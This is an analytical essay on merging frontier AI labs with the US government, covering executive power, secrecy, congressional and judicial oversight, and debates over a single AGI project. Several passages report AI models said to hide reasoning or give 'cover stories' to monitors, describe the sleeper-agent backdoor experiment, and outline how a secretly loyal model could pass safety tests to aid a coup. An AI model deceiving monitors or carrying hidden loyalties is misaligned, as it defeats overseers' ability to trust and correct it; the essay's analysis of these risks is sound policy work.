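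The political scientist Linda Weiss is less inclined to think that either side dominates. In *America Inc.?* (2014) she argues that US national security agencies and private companies have depended on each other since the Second World War. The agencies funded risky technology and bought the early products, but later had to offer companies work with commercial uses because military sales alone no longer attracted them. Her account fits Sandia well but frontier labs less well, because private investors paid for most of what the labs have built and the agencies are trying to gain influence afterwards.

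### What happened when the Pentagon came to need SpaceX

A contractor has much more leverage over the government when it owns the technology and no competitor can match it. SpaceX's rockets carry many of the country's military satellites, and its Dragon capsule was the only American spacecraft regularly taking crews to the International Space Station in 2025. During a public quarrel that June, President Trump threatened to end Elon Musk's government contracts. Musk replied that SpaceX would start retiring Dragon, but withdrew the threat within hours. Officials then reviewed the company's contracts and, according to the Wall Street Journal, concluded that the government couldn't do without most of them.

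The dependence also extended to combat. In September 2022 Musk, a private citizen, in effect vetoed a Ukrainian attack on Russian ships near Crimea by refusing Ukraine's request to turn on Starlink there. The next year the Pentagon signed a contract for Starlink service in Ukraine, which gave it more say over how the service ran.

The government has tried to keep SpaceX's competitors in business. In April 2025 the Space Force planned to give SpaceX 28 of its 54 most demanding launches over the following years, United Launch Alliance 19 and Blue Origin seven. This costs more than choosing the cheapest supplier, but it strengthens the government's bargaining position by giving it better alternatives to any one company. A merger of the leading AI labs would weaken that position by reducing the alternatives.

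SpaceX still depends on the government for launch licences and radio frequencies, and neither side carried out its threat in 2025. The episode is better evidence of mutual dependence than of company dominance. But Musk kept control of SpaceX throughout, and officials who disliked him had to keep dealing with him.

### Who speaks for the lab?

A government that wanted to win over a lab would first have to work out who controls it. Anthropic divides control in an unusual way, according to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) it filed in October before selling shares to the public. Its seven co-founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, holds another share that elects a majority of the board.

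Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, notes that suppliers such as Google and Broadcom bought Anthropic stock alongside public investors. If the US government bought every share on public sale, it would still have only 49.9% of the general vote, and the founders could outvote it. To gain a real say, it would need something like its golden share in US Steel.

*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes two exceptions. If most of the founders can't agree, their share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares. If their joint company has fewer than three founders for 90 days, the share disappears. A government that already owned a large block of shares could therefore gain from a split among the founders, or from the departure of most of them.

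The government could also gain influence through the trust. Two of the four current trustees have ties to national security. Richard Fontaine runs a Washington think tank on the subject, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government. That doesn't make them agents of the state, and they may be better than most people at recognising a bad request from it.

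In a crisis, though, officials would probably call Dario Amodei, not the trustees. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They act mainly by choosing directors, which is too slow to affect a decision that officials want the same day. Mowshowitz (2026) also concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. Anthropic's structure protects the founders well against shareholders, but not against an export letter from the government.

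### Who knows what the lab has built?

Officials can't direct a model they don't know about. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported on 24 November that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' debates described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Employees were discussing whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies, and some thought training should stop.

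Models that never leave a lab could escape the government's voluntary testing. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) described Model 2, which Anthropic was using heavily for coding and other internal work and had no plans to release. The public knew about it because Anthropic chose to publish a report.

An internal model could also strengthen the lab's position in a negotiation. It might help the lab's staff write better software, find weaknesses in networks or plan their dealings with officials, who would be working with an older model. In 2025, *America's Superintelligence Project* quoted a former researcher who said that the government "doesn't really know what's going on in the labs", and that labs tried to crack down on staff they suspected of talking to it. Officials have seen more since then, but mostly what the labs agreed to show them.

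Mills's report also suggests that a lab may not act as a single agent with a single aim, since some employees feared that their executives would put profit before safety. These employees might help the government, officially or otherwise, if they trusted it more than their bosses. Anthropic answered that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe and that the company might slow down even at a cost. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

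The lab's knowledge has limits too. Mills's sources said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. If that is right, a lab's executives could be sincerely confident about what their model will do and still be wrong. They would still know more than the officials, but neither side would be fully in control.

### Officials, executives, or a few of each

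The case for state dominance is that determined officials can overrule the people who build or own a technology. They can close a data centre, and its owner has no equivalent power over them. During the Second World War, officials took technology away from the scientists who developed it and gave it to a company they preferred. The government would be in the best position to dominate a merged AI project if it owned the computers, held a copy of the weights and employed enough experts to run the model without the lab. The US government didn't have all of that in 2026, and would need years to build it.

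The lab might dominate a merged project because most of the decisions would be technical. Engineers might make thousands of small decisions a year, which would determine the dozen or so big questions that officials settled. Political appointees also leave after a few years, and some hope to work for the industry next. A lab well ahead of its rivals could give the government everything it asked for in public and still decide what the next model would be good at.

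A third possibility is that a small group from both sides would run the project together and have more in common with one another than with the organisations they came from. Sandia's history includes several such people. Oliver Buckley, the president of Bell Telephone Laboratories, was on the Atomic Energy Commission's main advisory committee when the Commission asked his company to run Sandia. His deputy, Mervin Kelly, had written the study that supported bringing in an industrial manager. Donald Quarles went from Bell to become president of Sandia, and was later deputy secretary of defense. These men were among the few people who understood the problem and had permission to discuss it. Nothing in Furman's account suggests that they acted corruptly, and AT&T seems not to have wanted the job of running Sandia.

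Secrecy would make such a group more likely in an AI project. The officials couldn't tell most of their colleagues what they knew, and the executives couldn't tell most of their staff or shareholders, so they would depend on one another for information and for protection if something went wrong. They could also conceal that they had made a decision together. An executive could tell employees that the government required it, and an official could tell Congress that the experts had recommended it.

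This seems the most likely result of a full merger, at least in its first years, because officials would need the lab's knowledge and executives would need the state's permission. The members wouldn't necessarily be equals. The government replaced the companies that ran Hanford and Sandia and kept the plants working, so a contractor's position was never secure. An AI executive would be much harder to replace as long as nobody else could train the next model, but the president could remove the officials at any time.

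## How a merged project could strengthen the executive and weaken its checks

The US government is made up of bodies that check one another. Congress controls spending, judges decide what the law allows, and nearly three million federal employees carry out, delay or occasionally refuse what the president wants. The president would mostly control a merged security project, so it could shift power within the government toward the president, even if officials dominated the lab.

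### Why the project would sit under the president

The Constitution makes the president commander in chief, so he commands the Pentagon and the NSA, the agencies with the most obvious security uses for a frontier model.

The president also sets the rules for classifying information and granting security clearances, and courts rarely interfere. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the suspension of clearances held by staff at SentinelOne, a cybersecurity company that employed Chris Krebs, a former official who had rejected his claims of fraud in the 2020 election. SentinelOne could carry on because few of its staff needed clearances. A similar order could stop work at a merged lab where every researcher needed a clearance.

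Presidents get further authority by declaring emergencies. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, counts more than 40 national emergencies still in force. Congress can pass a resolution to end one, but the president can veto it, as Trump did in 2019 to keep the emergency he had declared to fund a border wall. Rozenshtein worries that AI will let hostile states attack power grids and banks at any time. A president would then always have a plausible emergency to declare, and the monitoring systems built in response to one attack would still be running when the next one came.

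The president can also replace the people in charge. In April 2025 Trump dismissed the NSA's director, Timothy Haugh, without a public explanation. Under the 2026 executive order, whoever holds that post decides which models count as "covered frontier models".

### What the White House withheld

Labs and officials can make rules together in secret. The administration has not published its framework for testing new models, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

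Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against the concentration of power, asked for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. It sued on 1 September. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration still declined to produce key documents.

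In a refusal dated 30 October and reported in November, the White House withheld all 30 records, totalling 60 pages, on its framework for reviewing AI models before release. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's list of these records. One is the framework itself, which is seven pages. Another, also seven pages, is a draft executive order, the only record the government cited on its legal authority for the scheme. The other 28 are messages telling labs which "trusted partners" could use a model before its release.

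Officials wrote that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". That is hard to reconcile with what a White House official told Axios in August: "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them". The executive order classified the tests of hacking ability and the threshold for covered models, but not the framework. Officials may have classified the framework later, or concluded that it revealed too much about the tests. Outsiders cannot tell without seeing the pages. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal by early November.

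The government also withheld the partners' names as confidential business information, because the names came from the labs' customer lists. This kept secret an official decision about who gets the most capable AI first. In a merged project, officials could cite the labs' trade secrets to withhold information, and executives could cite the government's classification rules.

Some of this secrecy is defensible. A published threshold might help a developer stay just below it, and a list of partners would help hackers choose targets. It is harder to see why the public can't read the rules on confidentiality or intellectual property, which Axios expected the framework to include. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) says the scheme has no legal authority "of any kind". That is probably too strong, since the government doesn't need a statute to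 look at a product that a company offers to show it, but the objection is stronger when officials choose which customers may have the product.

The secrecy also affects legislators and companies that have to make their own decisions. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) told the court that California legislators were about to vote on AI standards without having seen the federal framework. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that much of the industry didn't know the thresholds either. Semafor reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right had asked for the framework to be published.

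A private lab, however, doesn't have to answer freedom of information requests. In principle, a merged project might be more open than a private lab, because at least some of its records would belong to the government and a judge could review a refusal to release them.

### Congress would know less, and the project would need less of its money

Congress paid for the atomic bomb without most of its members knowing. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who led an investigation into wasteful war spending, asked about the plutonium plant at Hanford. The secretary of war asked him to drop the matter, and he did. Truman learned the details only after he became president in 1945.

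Congress now has intelligence committees whose members can hear secrets. But the law lets a president limit notice of the most sensitive covert operations to eight people: the party leaders in each chamber and the senior members of the two committees. In 2003, officials briefed Senator Jay Rockefeller under similar restrictions about a programme to monitor communications without warrants. He wrote to the vice president that, as neither a technician nor a lawyer, he couldn't evaluate the programme without consulting staff or outside experts, which the restrictions ruled out.

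A frontier model would be even harder to judge. Rozenshtein uses the legal scholar Ashley Deeks's term "double black box". The inner box is the model, which even its designers can't fully explain, and the outer box is official secrecy. In his example, a military AI detects an intruder in the power grid and disables foreign military networks within three minutes. The president hears about it at breakfast, and congressional leaders learn of it from CNN. But someone had approved the rules for a counterattack in advance. If Congress knew such rules existed, it could demand to see them or forbid them.

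Members of Congress can ask questions, but a letter from the minority party doesn't oblige anyone to answer. Gold (2026), in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, reported in October that two Democratic senators wanted to know how much the industry had influenced the framework.

Congress's strongest power is over money, because the executive may spend only what Congress has appropriated. After Congress cut off military aid to the Contra rebels in Nicaragua in the 1980s, White House staff tried to get around this limit by funding the rebels partly with profits from secret arms sales to Iran. Officials running a merged AI project would have less need for such schemes, because the lab has its own lawful income from customers and investors. In June, Anthropic promised the government computing power for its tests and research.

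Federal law generally forbids agencies to accept free services or to keep money from outside sources. A joint project might comply with those rules and still escape most of Congress's control if the lab owned the computers and paid for the training that officials wanted. Congress could still pass a law against the project or refuse to pay the officials who worked on it, but it would first have to find out about the project and then probably overcome a veto.

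### Courts would see fewer cases

Judges often defer to the executive on national security, sometimes without seeing the evidence. Under the state secrets privilege, the government can keep sensitive material out of a lawsuit. The Supreme Court established the modern privilege in 1953, in a case that three widows brought over the crash of a military plane carrying secret equipment. The justices accepted the Air Force's claim of secrecy without reading the accident report. The report, which became public decades later, described poor maintenance and revealed little about the equipment.

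A person who sues also needs standing, meaning a concrete injury that the court can trace to the defendant. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that a group of lawyers, journalists and human rights organisations could not challenge a surveillance law, because they couldn't show that the government was intercepting their communications. They had no practical way to show it because the targets were secret.

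The lab is often best placed to sue the government, as Anthropic was when it sued the Pentagon. In a merged project, the lab's executives would share responsibility for the government's decisions, so they would have little reason to sue over them and perhaps good reasons to prevent a lawsuit.

Courts could also be too slow. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) points out that AI systems might complete an unlawful act before a judge could stop it. The victims could then only seek a remedy afterwards, which is harder to get from the federal government. They might not even know whom to sue. For example, an AI system that hacked a politician's computer might not reveal that it worked for a federal agency.

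### Who would refuse an order?

Truman predicted that his successor, Eisenhower, would give orders as he had in the Army and that "nothing will happen." Officials misread instructions, delay them or never hear of them, and Rozenshtein, who used to work in the Justice Department, considers this friction the real limit on presidents.

He expects AI to remove much of it. An agency could train a model on a president's speeches and orders, then use it to check every memo against his wishes and to guess his opinion on matters he has never considered, such as a permit to build on wetlands. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, which was cutting the federal workforce, used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort employees' replies to an email offering them the option to resign. DiNapoli (2026), responding to Rozenshtein, considers how a model centred on the Oval Office could also affect official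 records.

The Llama example shows that a president can automate part of the civil service with an open model, without fusion. Fusion would give the president the best model and influence over its training, including over which orders it is trained to refuse.

Officials have constrained a president before by refusing to cooperate. In March 2004 leaders of the Justice Department decided that part of the warrantless surveillance programme was unlawful and would not approve it. President George W. Bush renewed the programme without their approval, but changed it after they and the director of the FBI prepared to resign. O'Keefe and colleagues note that human officials have several reasons to refuse: the law protects them if they refuse to break it, a later president might prosecute them if they do break it, and they have consciences. They expect AI systems to have none of these reasons unless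 someone builds in a substitute.

One possible substitute is an AI that obeys the law. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents that will not break the laws that bind people. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the government should verify that agents will obey the law, even when instructed to break it, before giving them any official power.

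In principle, such an agent could be a better check than a frightened official because it has no career or family to protect. But laws are often unclear, and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel usually settles what they mean within the executive branch. In 2002, that office approved brutal interrogation methods in an opinion it later withdrew. An agent that trusted the opinion would have treated the interrogations as lawful. In a merged project, the executive could influence both the agent's training and the legal advice it relied on.

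### Fewer people to talk, and no rival to ask

Officials and soldiers who can't stop an abuse can sometimes expose it, as they did with the My Lai massacre in Vietnam and the torture at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. O'Keefe and colleagues expect the government's AI systems to keep its secrets by design, which could tempt officials to give them the most controversial work.

A serious abuse is much less likely to be exposed when far fewer people work on a project. Rozenshtein reports that with the Pentagon's Project Maven, 20 people now do what once took 2,000. Suppose each person on a project independently has a one in 1,000 chance of exposing a serious abuse. With 2,000 people, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999^2000, or about 86%. With 20 people, it is about 2%. Real colleagues influence one another, and many of the 2,000 would never see anything worth reporting, so the true gap may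 be smaller.

A merger could also restrict what the lab's own staff can disclose. In 2026 employees of the leading labs signed public letters, supported a rival in court and told reporters about models they considered unsafe. If the government classified the same work, telling a reporter about it could be a crime. Federal law gives some protection to intelligence employees who complain to an inspector general or a congressional committee, but not to those who give classified information to a newspaper.

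Rival labs are also a check, because a committee that doubts what officials say about a model can ask another company whether the claim is plausible. If the project absorbed all the leading labs, nobody outside it would have a model good enough to check such claims. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that Congress and the courts may need better AI tools of their own to keep up with the executive, but after a full merger they would have to get the best tools from the executive's partner.

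### Three ways AI could help someone seize power

Anyone trying to seize power illegally has always needed many helpers, who could defeat the attempt if enough of them refused. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this check in three ways.

In the first, a head of state or military commander replaces people with AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader. In the second, someone at a lab trains a model to be secretly loyal to them. The model passes its safety tests and may help build later models with the same loyalty, until the armed forces are relying on them. In the third, a few people get exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, planning, persuasion or weapons design, and use it to gain power until nobody can stop them.

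The idea that a model could have hidden loyalties has some experimental support. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Teaching a model to recognise a year is much simpler than teaching it to plan a coup, but the experiment shows that a model can behave well in ordinary tests and still respond differently to a hidden trigger.

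| Route | How fusion could make it easier | How fusion could make it harder |
|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty to a leader | The president gains influence over training, and no separate company can refuse | A lab's chief executive would have officials watching whom the models obey |
| Hidden loyalty | Fewer outsiders may inspect the model, and one model may run in many agencies | Vetting and government tests could catch an employee acting alone |
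| Exclusive access | Pooled labs leave no equal outside, and secrecy limits who may use the model | Executives would find it harder to keep their best model from officials |

Overall, merging a lab with the state makes it harder for the lab's executives to seize power and easier for a president to do so. Its effect on hidden loyalties depends on who inspects for them. Officials who distrust the executives would be useful, but officials plotting with the executives would be worse than no inspectors at all, because their approval would falsely reassure everyone else.

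The argument is strongest if AI can replace nearly all the helpers a plotter needs. If it can replace only half the soldiers and officials, the other half would have some warning and could still refuse. A president would also face armed forces that buy AI from several suppliers, unless a merger had left only one supplier.

### How well the existing checks might hold

Elections are the most obvious check on a president who abuses a merged project. The president can lose office, and a successor can open the files and prosecute. This should deter many officials, though voters can't easily punish abuses they haven't heard of. Rozenshtein also imagines a president using AI to send each citizen a different defence of the same scandal, and he finds no clear limit on this in current constitutional law. Even if the president lost a fair election, the next one would inherit the project's powers and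 might have little wish to give them up.

The states are harder for a president to control. They run elections, employ most of the country's police and have their own courts and AI laws. A president who wanted to take over the country would need many state officials to cooperate or give way. But the states are a weaker check on a federal project itself, because federal law overrides theirs and few state officials could see classified plans.

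Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies, can see classified information. But Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025. A judge ruled that September that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them. Rozenshtein proposes an independent inspector general for AI with technical staff, but acknowledges that the agencies it oversees might come to influence it.

The joint committee that oversaw atomic energy from 1946 to 1977 is a better precedent for the intelligence committees than Rockefeller's letter. Its 18 members had a legal right to full and current information about the atomic energy programme, including weapons, and it became one of the most powerful committees Congress has ever had. Its history suggests that Congress can maintain strong oversight of a secret technology if it insists on it from the start.

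Courts also ruled against the executive in 2026, including on emergency powers. In February the Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act doesn't let a president impose tariffs. Judge Lin blocked most of the measures against Anthropic. These rulings count against Rozenshtein's claim that courts "defer almost automatically" when a president cites security and an emergency. But the importers could show judges their tariff bills, and Anthropic could point to public posts by the president and Hegseth. A person whom a classified model wrongly marked as a threat might never learn enough to sue.

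## Whether fusion concentrates power more than the alternatives

A merged project could free a president from many of the usual checks, but a private lab can also have power that nobody outside it can check. Whether fusion concentrates power therefore depends on what it replaces. Critics of fusion tend to compare it with several companies competing under the law, while defenders tend to compare it with one company that no government can restrain.

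### Two ways to measure concentration

One measure of the concentration of power is how many independent veto points a major decision must pass. A veto point is independent only if its holder can find out about the decision and the decision-maker can't dismiss them for refusing. An agency lawyer whom the president can dismiss is not an independent check, even though the lawyer might refuse the president's order.

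The other measure is the decision-maker's share of models, compute and armed force. A mayor who can set parking charges without anyone's approval still has little power. At the other extreme, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government if AI starts improving fast enough, according to *AGI and World Government*, a note from Forethought, a research institute that studies the arrival of advanced AI. The note also allows for a less dramatic outcome, in which competitors soon catch up and existing governments cope.

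A lab can veto a government project only if the government can't use another lab instead. Suppose the government approaches four labs, and each independently has a 60% chance of refusing. If the project needs all four, there is about a 97% chance that at least one will refuse and block it. If any one lab is enough, the project is blocked only if all four refuse, which has about a 13% chance of happening. Usually one lab is enough, so competition is better at exposing abuses, and at giving Congress or the public another model to use, than at stopping a determined government.

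### A secret surveillance order under four arrangements

Ball (2026), in *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, imagines federal agencies identifying protesters by matching their anonymous social media accounts against legally purchased bulk data, while AI personas run by the FBI talk their way into the protesters' private chat groups. Suppose a president secretly orders an agency to do this to political critics across the country, using the best model available. Suppose also that the head of a lab might secretly use the same model to spy on journalists, rivals and regulators.

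If one lab is outside state control, the president has to ask for its help and can't do much if the chief executive refuses. This veto is strong, but it depends on one person, who might agree to help in return for a favour. If the lab does its own spying, nobody outside the company can stop it. The board or the staff might, unless the chief executive controls the board and AI does most of the staff's work.

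Regulated private labs can each refuse the president and sue if the government punishes them. Anthropic did both over the mass surveillance of Americans. But the Pentagon then bought from its competitors, and Anthropic could not see how the military used a model that was already installed. A lab's real chance to refuse comes when it negotiates the contract, perhaps years before anyone gives an order.

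The government could also try to compel a lab under the Defense Production Act. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, finds the act ambiguous in ways that could help either side, depending on what officials demand. Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, written for the Cato Institute, warns that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits. The same lab would have a harder time getting away with spying of its own, because federal officials, state prosecutors and judges could all act against it.

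Where several labs are each tied to the state, their executives have a say in which uses are permitted and can still refuse. But refusing would put most of a company's business at risk, its executives would be unlikely to sue, and the president needs only one lab to agree. Government officials inside each lab would make it harder for the company to spy for its own purposes, though state prosecutors might not get to see the evidence if it did.

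If there were one merged project, its executives could refuse the president's orders only if they really shared control and the president couldn't replace them. No other lab would have a comparable model with which to detect the project's spying. Officials could stop the executives from spying for their own purposes if they understood the project well enough to notice.

The table counts only people who would probably know about the order and couldn't be dismissed by the person giving it. Congress and the courts could act under any of the four arrangements if they learned of the surveillance.

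| Arrangement | Vetoes on the president's order | Outside vetoes on the lab's own spying | Capability behind the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lab outside state control | 1: the chief executive | 0 | The best model, but no police or army |
| Several private labs under regulation | 2: the lab and a judge, though another lab may agree | 3: federal officials, state prosecutors and judges | One of several good models |
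| Several labs, each tied to the state | 1: the lab's executives, though another lab may agree | 1 or 2: federal officials and perhaps state prosecutors | Several good models in separate hands, with state force available |
| One merged project | 0 or 1: the project's executives | 1: federal officials | The best model, most of the compute, and state force |

Most of these counts could reasonably be one higher or lower. Even so, a merged project looks worse than regulated private labs for both kinds of spying, and it looks better than an uncontrolled lab only as protection against the lab itself. But the case for a single project is mostly about how to build dangerous models, not about surveillance with models that already exist.

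### One Western project or several?

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, who both worked on *AI-Enabled Coups*, examined that case in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They use "centralising" to mean merging the existing projects or shutting down all but the leader, and "Western" to mean mostly American. Davidson later specified that only one project would do pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model. Their conclusion therefore applies to a full merger, not to several labs that each have close ties to the Pentagon.

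A single Western project would have no Western competitor to beat, so it should have less reason to neglect safety. But teams within it might still race one another, and regulation could slow a race between separate companies. Competition also has some benefits, since rivals examine one another's models and may publish safety research to look responsible.

A merger could ease the race with China or intensify it. If the United States pooled its chips and got further ahead, it could have time to pause before building superintelligence. But China might merge its own labs, and do it faster, or blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. Bureaucracy could also slow the American project, and a government that had justified the merger as necessary to beat China would find it politically hard to stop.

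It is similarly uncertain whether a merger would better protect models against theft. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and more help from the government, but it would attract earlier and more serious attacks. If it grew large enough, its extra staff and buildings would give spies more ways in. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a merger would probably protect models more against weaker thieves than against China, which has the resources to steal them and would have an even stronger motive to do so.

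They are more confident that a merger would concentrate power. It removes the competitors who have both the expertise to spot wrongdoing and a reason to expose it. It also removes the commercial pressure to sell the best models widely, so the rest of the world would have weaker AI than the project does. And because the president's time is limited, the White House can work more closely with one project than with five. The government could write checks on power into a single project's rules, but it could also repeal them. Competition is harder to remove, because a company that stops competing loses its customers.

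Hadshar and Davidson think centralising is "probably net bad" because of these effects on power, though they call this guess very uncertain. They are more confident that nobody should be sure it would be good. They also think the number of projects matters less than whether the government designs and supervises them well.

Events since 2024 support some of their assumptions better than others. They expected China to respond to an American merger, which is plausible given the suspicion each government showed in 2026. They also thought it "pretty feasible" to regulate the harmful effects of racing between companies, but two years later the US government was still relying on voluntary promises and emergency powers.

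Their argument would have little practical value if a single project were inevitable, so they dispute that too. They reason that a second company can survive if total revenue is more than double the cost of building AGI. For example, if building it costs $100 billion and customers would pay $250 billion, two companies could each take $125 billion and make a profit. But competition lowers prices, so the two might have much less than $250 billion to divide.

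A later note from the same institute, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, is more favourable to a monopoly. It argues that one developer should have at least a short period without competitors, so that the developer can slow down, secure the weights and ban especially dangerous uses. But it also argues that no single country should end up controlling superintelligence, which rules out the American project that Hadshar and Davidson had in mind.

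### The objection from loss of control

A reader commenting on the forum version of *Should there be just one western AGI project* compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn. Some balls are AIs that do what people want, and others are misaligned AIs that pursue their own aims. More projects mean more draws. The reader thought one bad draw would do more harm than a good draw could prevent, because destroying is easier than protecting, so a safe AI that arrived three months before a dangerous one might not help much.

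If each of five projects had an independent 5% chance of losing control of its AI, the chance that at least one did so would be about 23%. But the chances wouldn't be independent, because labs use similar methods and would tend to make the same mistakes. A single project would also face the risk more than once, because it would train one model after another.

Davidson replied that one good lab might make the others safer. It could share a method for keeping AI under control, prove by experiment that standard training produces power-seeking models, or show that careful development is commercially viable. The reader thought that, if they happened, the first had a 75% chance of meaningfully changing the risk of catastrophe, the second 30% and the third 20%, but doubted that companies would give valuable methods to competitors. Davidson accepted that the balance could reverse once AI was superhuman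 and could design world-ending weapons. That point may be much closer now that labs reportedly have internal models they struggle to contain.

The reader also argued that strict enough regulation is centralisation, because one body would decide who may train what. Davidson disagreed, since a regulator that can forbid a training run doesn't have the resulting model. The difference is real by the two measures of concentration, because the regulator adds a veto without acquiring the capability.

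People's verdict on a merger can depend on how likely they think loss of control is. Suppose a merger cuts that risk by a fifth but raises the chance that someone seizes power from 2% to 5%, and suppose both outcomes are equally bad. If the original risk of losing control is 10%, the merger lowers it by two percentage points, which is less than the three points it adds to the risk of a power seizure. If the original risk is 40%, the merger lowers it by eight points and still adds only three. With these invented numbers, the merger reduces the combined risk only if the original risk of losing control is above 15%.

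Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of disaster from misaligned AI below 10%. They acknowledge that they haven't modelled the trade-off and that many people put the risk higher. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Someone with Hubinger's estimate could accept everything Hadshar and Davidson claim about power and still reach the opposite verdict.

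Hadshar and Davidson also doubt that a merger would reduce the risk of losing control by much, because China would speed up. If the reduction is close to zero, the size of the original risk hardly affects the case for a merger. The risks of losing control and of concentrating power may also be connected. Someone who trained an AI to be secretly loyal would also be teaching it to cheat in safety tests, which would make it harder for anyone to control.

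Other readers expected a merger to slow progress, which people who think AI is moving too fast might welcome. One pointed to nuclear fusion research, where most funding went to a single reactor design for about half a century. Another answered that the field had probably been waiting for better magnets and materials anyway. Even *AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided warning about a single project, concedes that separate developers may find it harder to agree on high safety standards.

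### Kokotajlo's case against secrecy

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, takes loss of control very seriously and opposes a small secret project. In April 2025 he argued that training AGI in secret would make both loss of control and the concentration of power more likely. When only a small group knows what a model can do, few researchers can look for signs that it is misaligned, and their careers depend on the project. The same group also decides what the model values and whom it obeys, without outsiders knowing that the decision is being made.

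In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo described a world with only a handful of superintelligent systems, which would in effect control everything, including robot armies and the information people see. He therefore wants democratic processes to decide what values those systems should have, and he wants countries to make agreements on AI and verify them through the hardware. He gives the good future he has in mind a 25–30% chance.

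If Kokotajlo is right, a secret merger could increase both the danger from AI and the danger from people, so the choice is not simply which of the two to reduce. Private labs can also keep secrets, but they lack the government's power to classify them.

Details published for outside researchers also reach Chinese labs and criminals. This is a strong reason not to publish weights or training methods. It is a much weaker reason to hide what a model can do, what its developers trained it to value, or which tests it failed, because outsiders can use that information to object to a model but not to build one.

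### Public ownership against private owners

In November 2026 the journalist Spencer Ackerman called control of AI a "sovereignty question" and argued that the owners of AI companies should receive nothing when the public takes the companies over. A year earlier, in Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, he had argued that a few very rich people control what they themselves call a strategic resource, and that only the state has comparable power. The legal scholar Julie Cohen (2025) similarly argues that technology oligarchs are reshaping public administration to suit themselves, and that they see AGI as part of a future that they alone would define.

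Ackerman's method fits badly with his worries about the "Security State". He would wait for the AI companies to need a bailout, then use the Defense Production Act to impose prices close to confiscation and perhaps put the companies into receivership. He expects that by then the military will have operational control of the data centres, and that judges will hesitate because the government will be citing national security. This would move power from the owners to the Pentagon and weaken the courts. He hopes the Act could later be used to move the industry away from military work, but admits he has no full programme for doing so.

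Public ownership could take a less military form. Schneier and Sanders would turn OpenAI and Anthropic into civilian agencies under congressional oversight if the market rejected the companies, and would have local or regional bodies own the data centres, much like water utilities. Those bodies could refuse some federal requests, so the plan would keep more independent vetoes than Ackerman's. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) doubts that changing the owner would be enough, because it sees AI as a tool for cheapening labour and concentrating power under any owner.

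### Government control as a threat to liberty

Adam Thierer has the opposite fear. In a June 2026 essay for the R Street Institute, he argues that if the government becomes a partner in AI companies, how a model is designed and what it may answer become political decisions. He notes that the government used its golden share to keep a steelworks open, and expects officials with similar influence over an AI company to use it to shape what the models say. He quotes the free speech campaigner Greg Lukianoff, who warns that a government monopoly on advanced AI could "dominate and distort the production of knowledge itself".

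Thierer warns that "control points will multiply" under such partnerships. By this he means places where officials can apply pressure, which are nearly the opposite of veto points. If the officials on a project's board, in its security office and on its release committee all answer to the president, the president has three ways to get the same result, even though the project might appear to have many checks.

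He also expects the companies to gain influence over the state. He cites the economist Alfred Kahn, who observed that regulators responsible for an industry's performance gradually come to identify the public interest with that of the existing companies. In the late 1970s President Carter put Kahn in charge of the board that regulated airline routes and fares. Kahn concluded that the only effective remedy was to abolish the board.

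Thierer prefers competition, broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. That works as long as there is competition, but his essay offers little help if one lab gets far ahead. One of his examples also shows that private ownership isn't enough to stop officials from interfering. He describes how the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission threatened the licences of privately owned broadcasters over their coverage of the Iran war.

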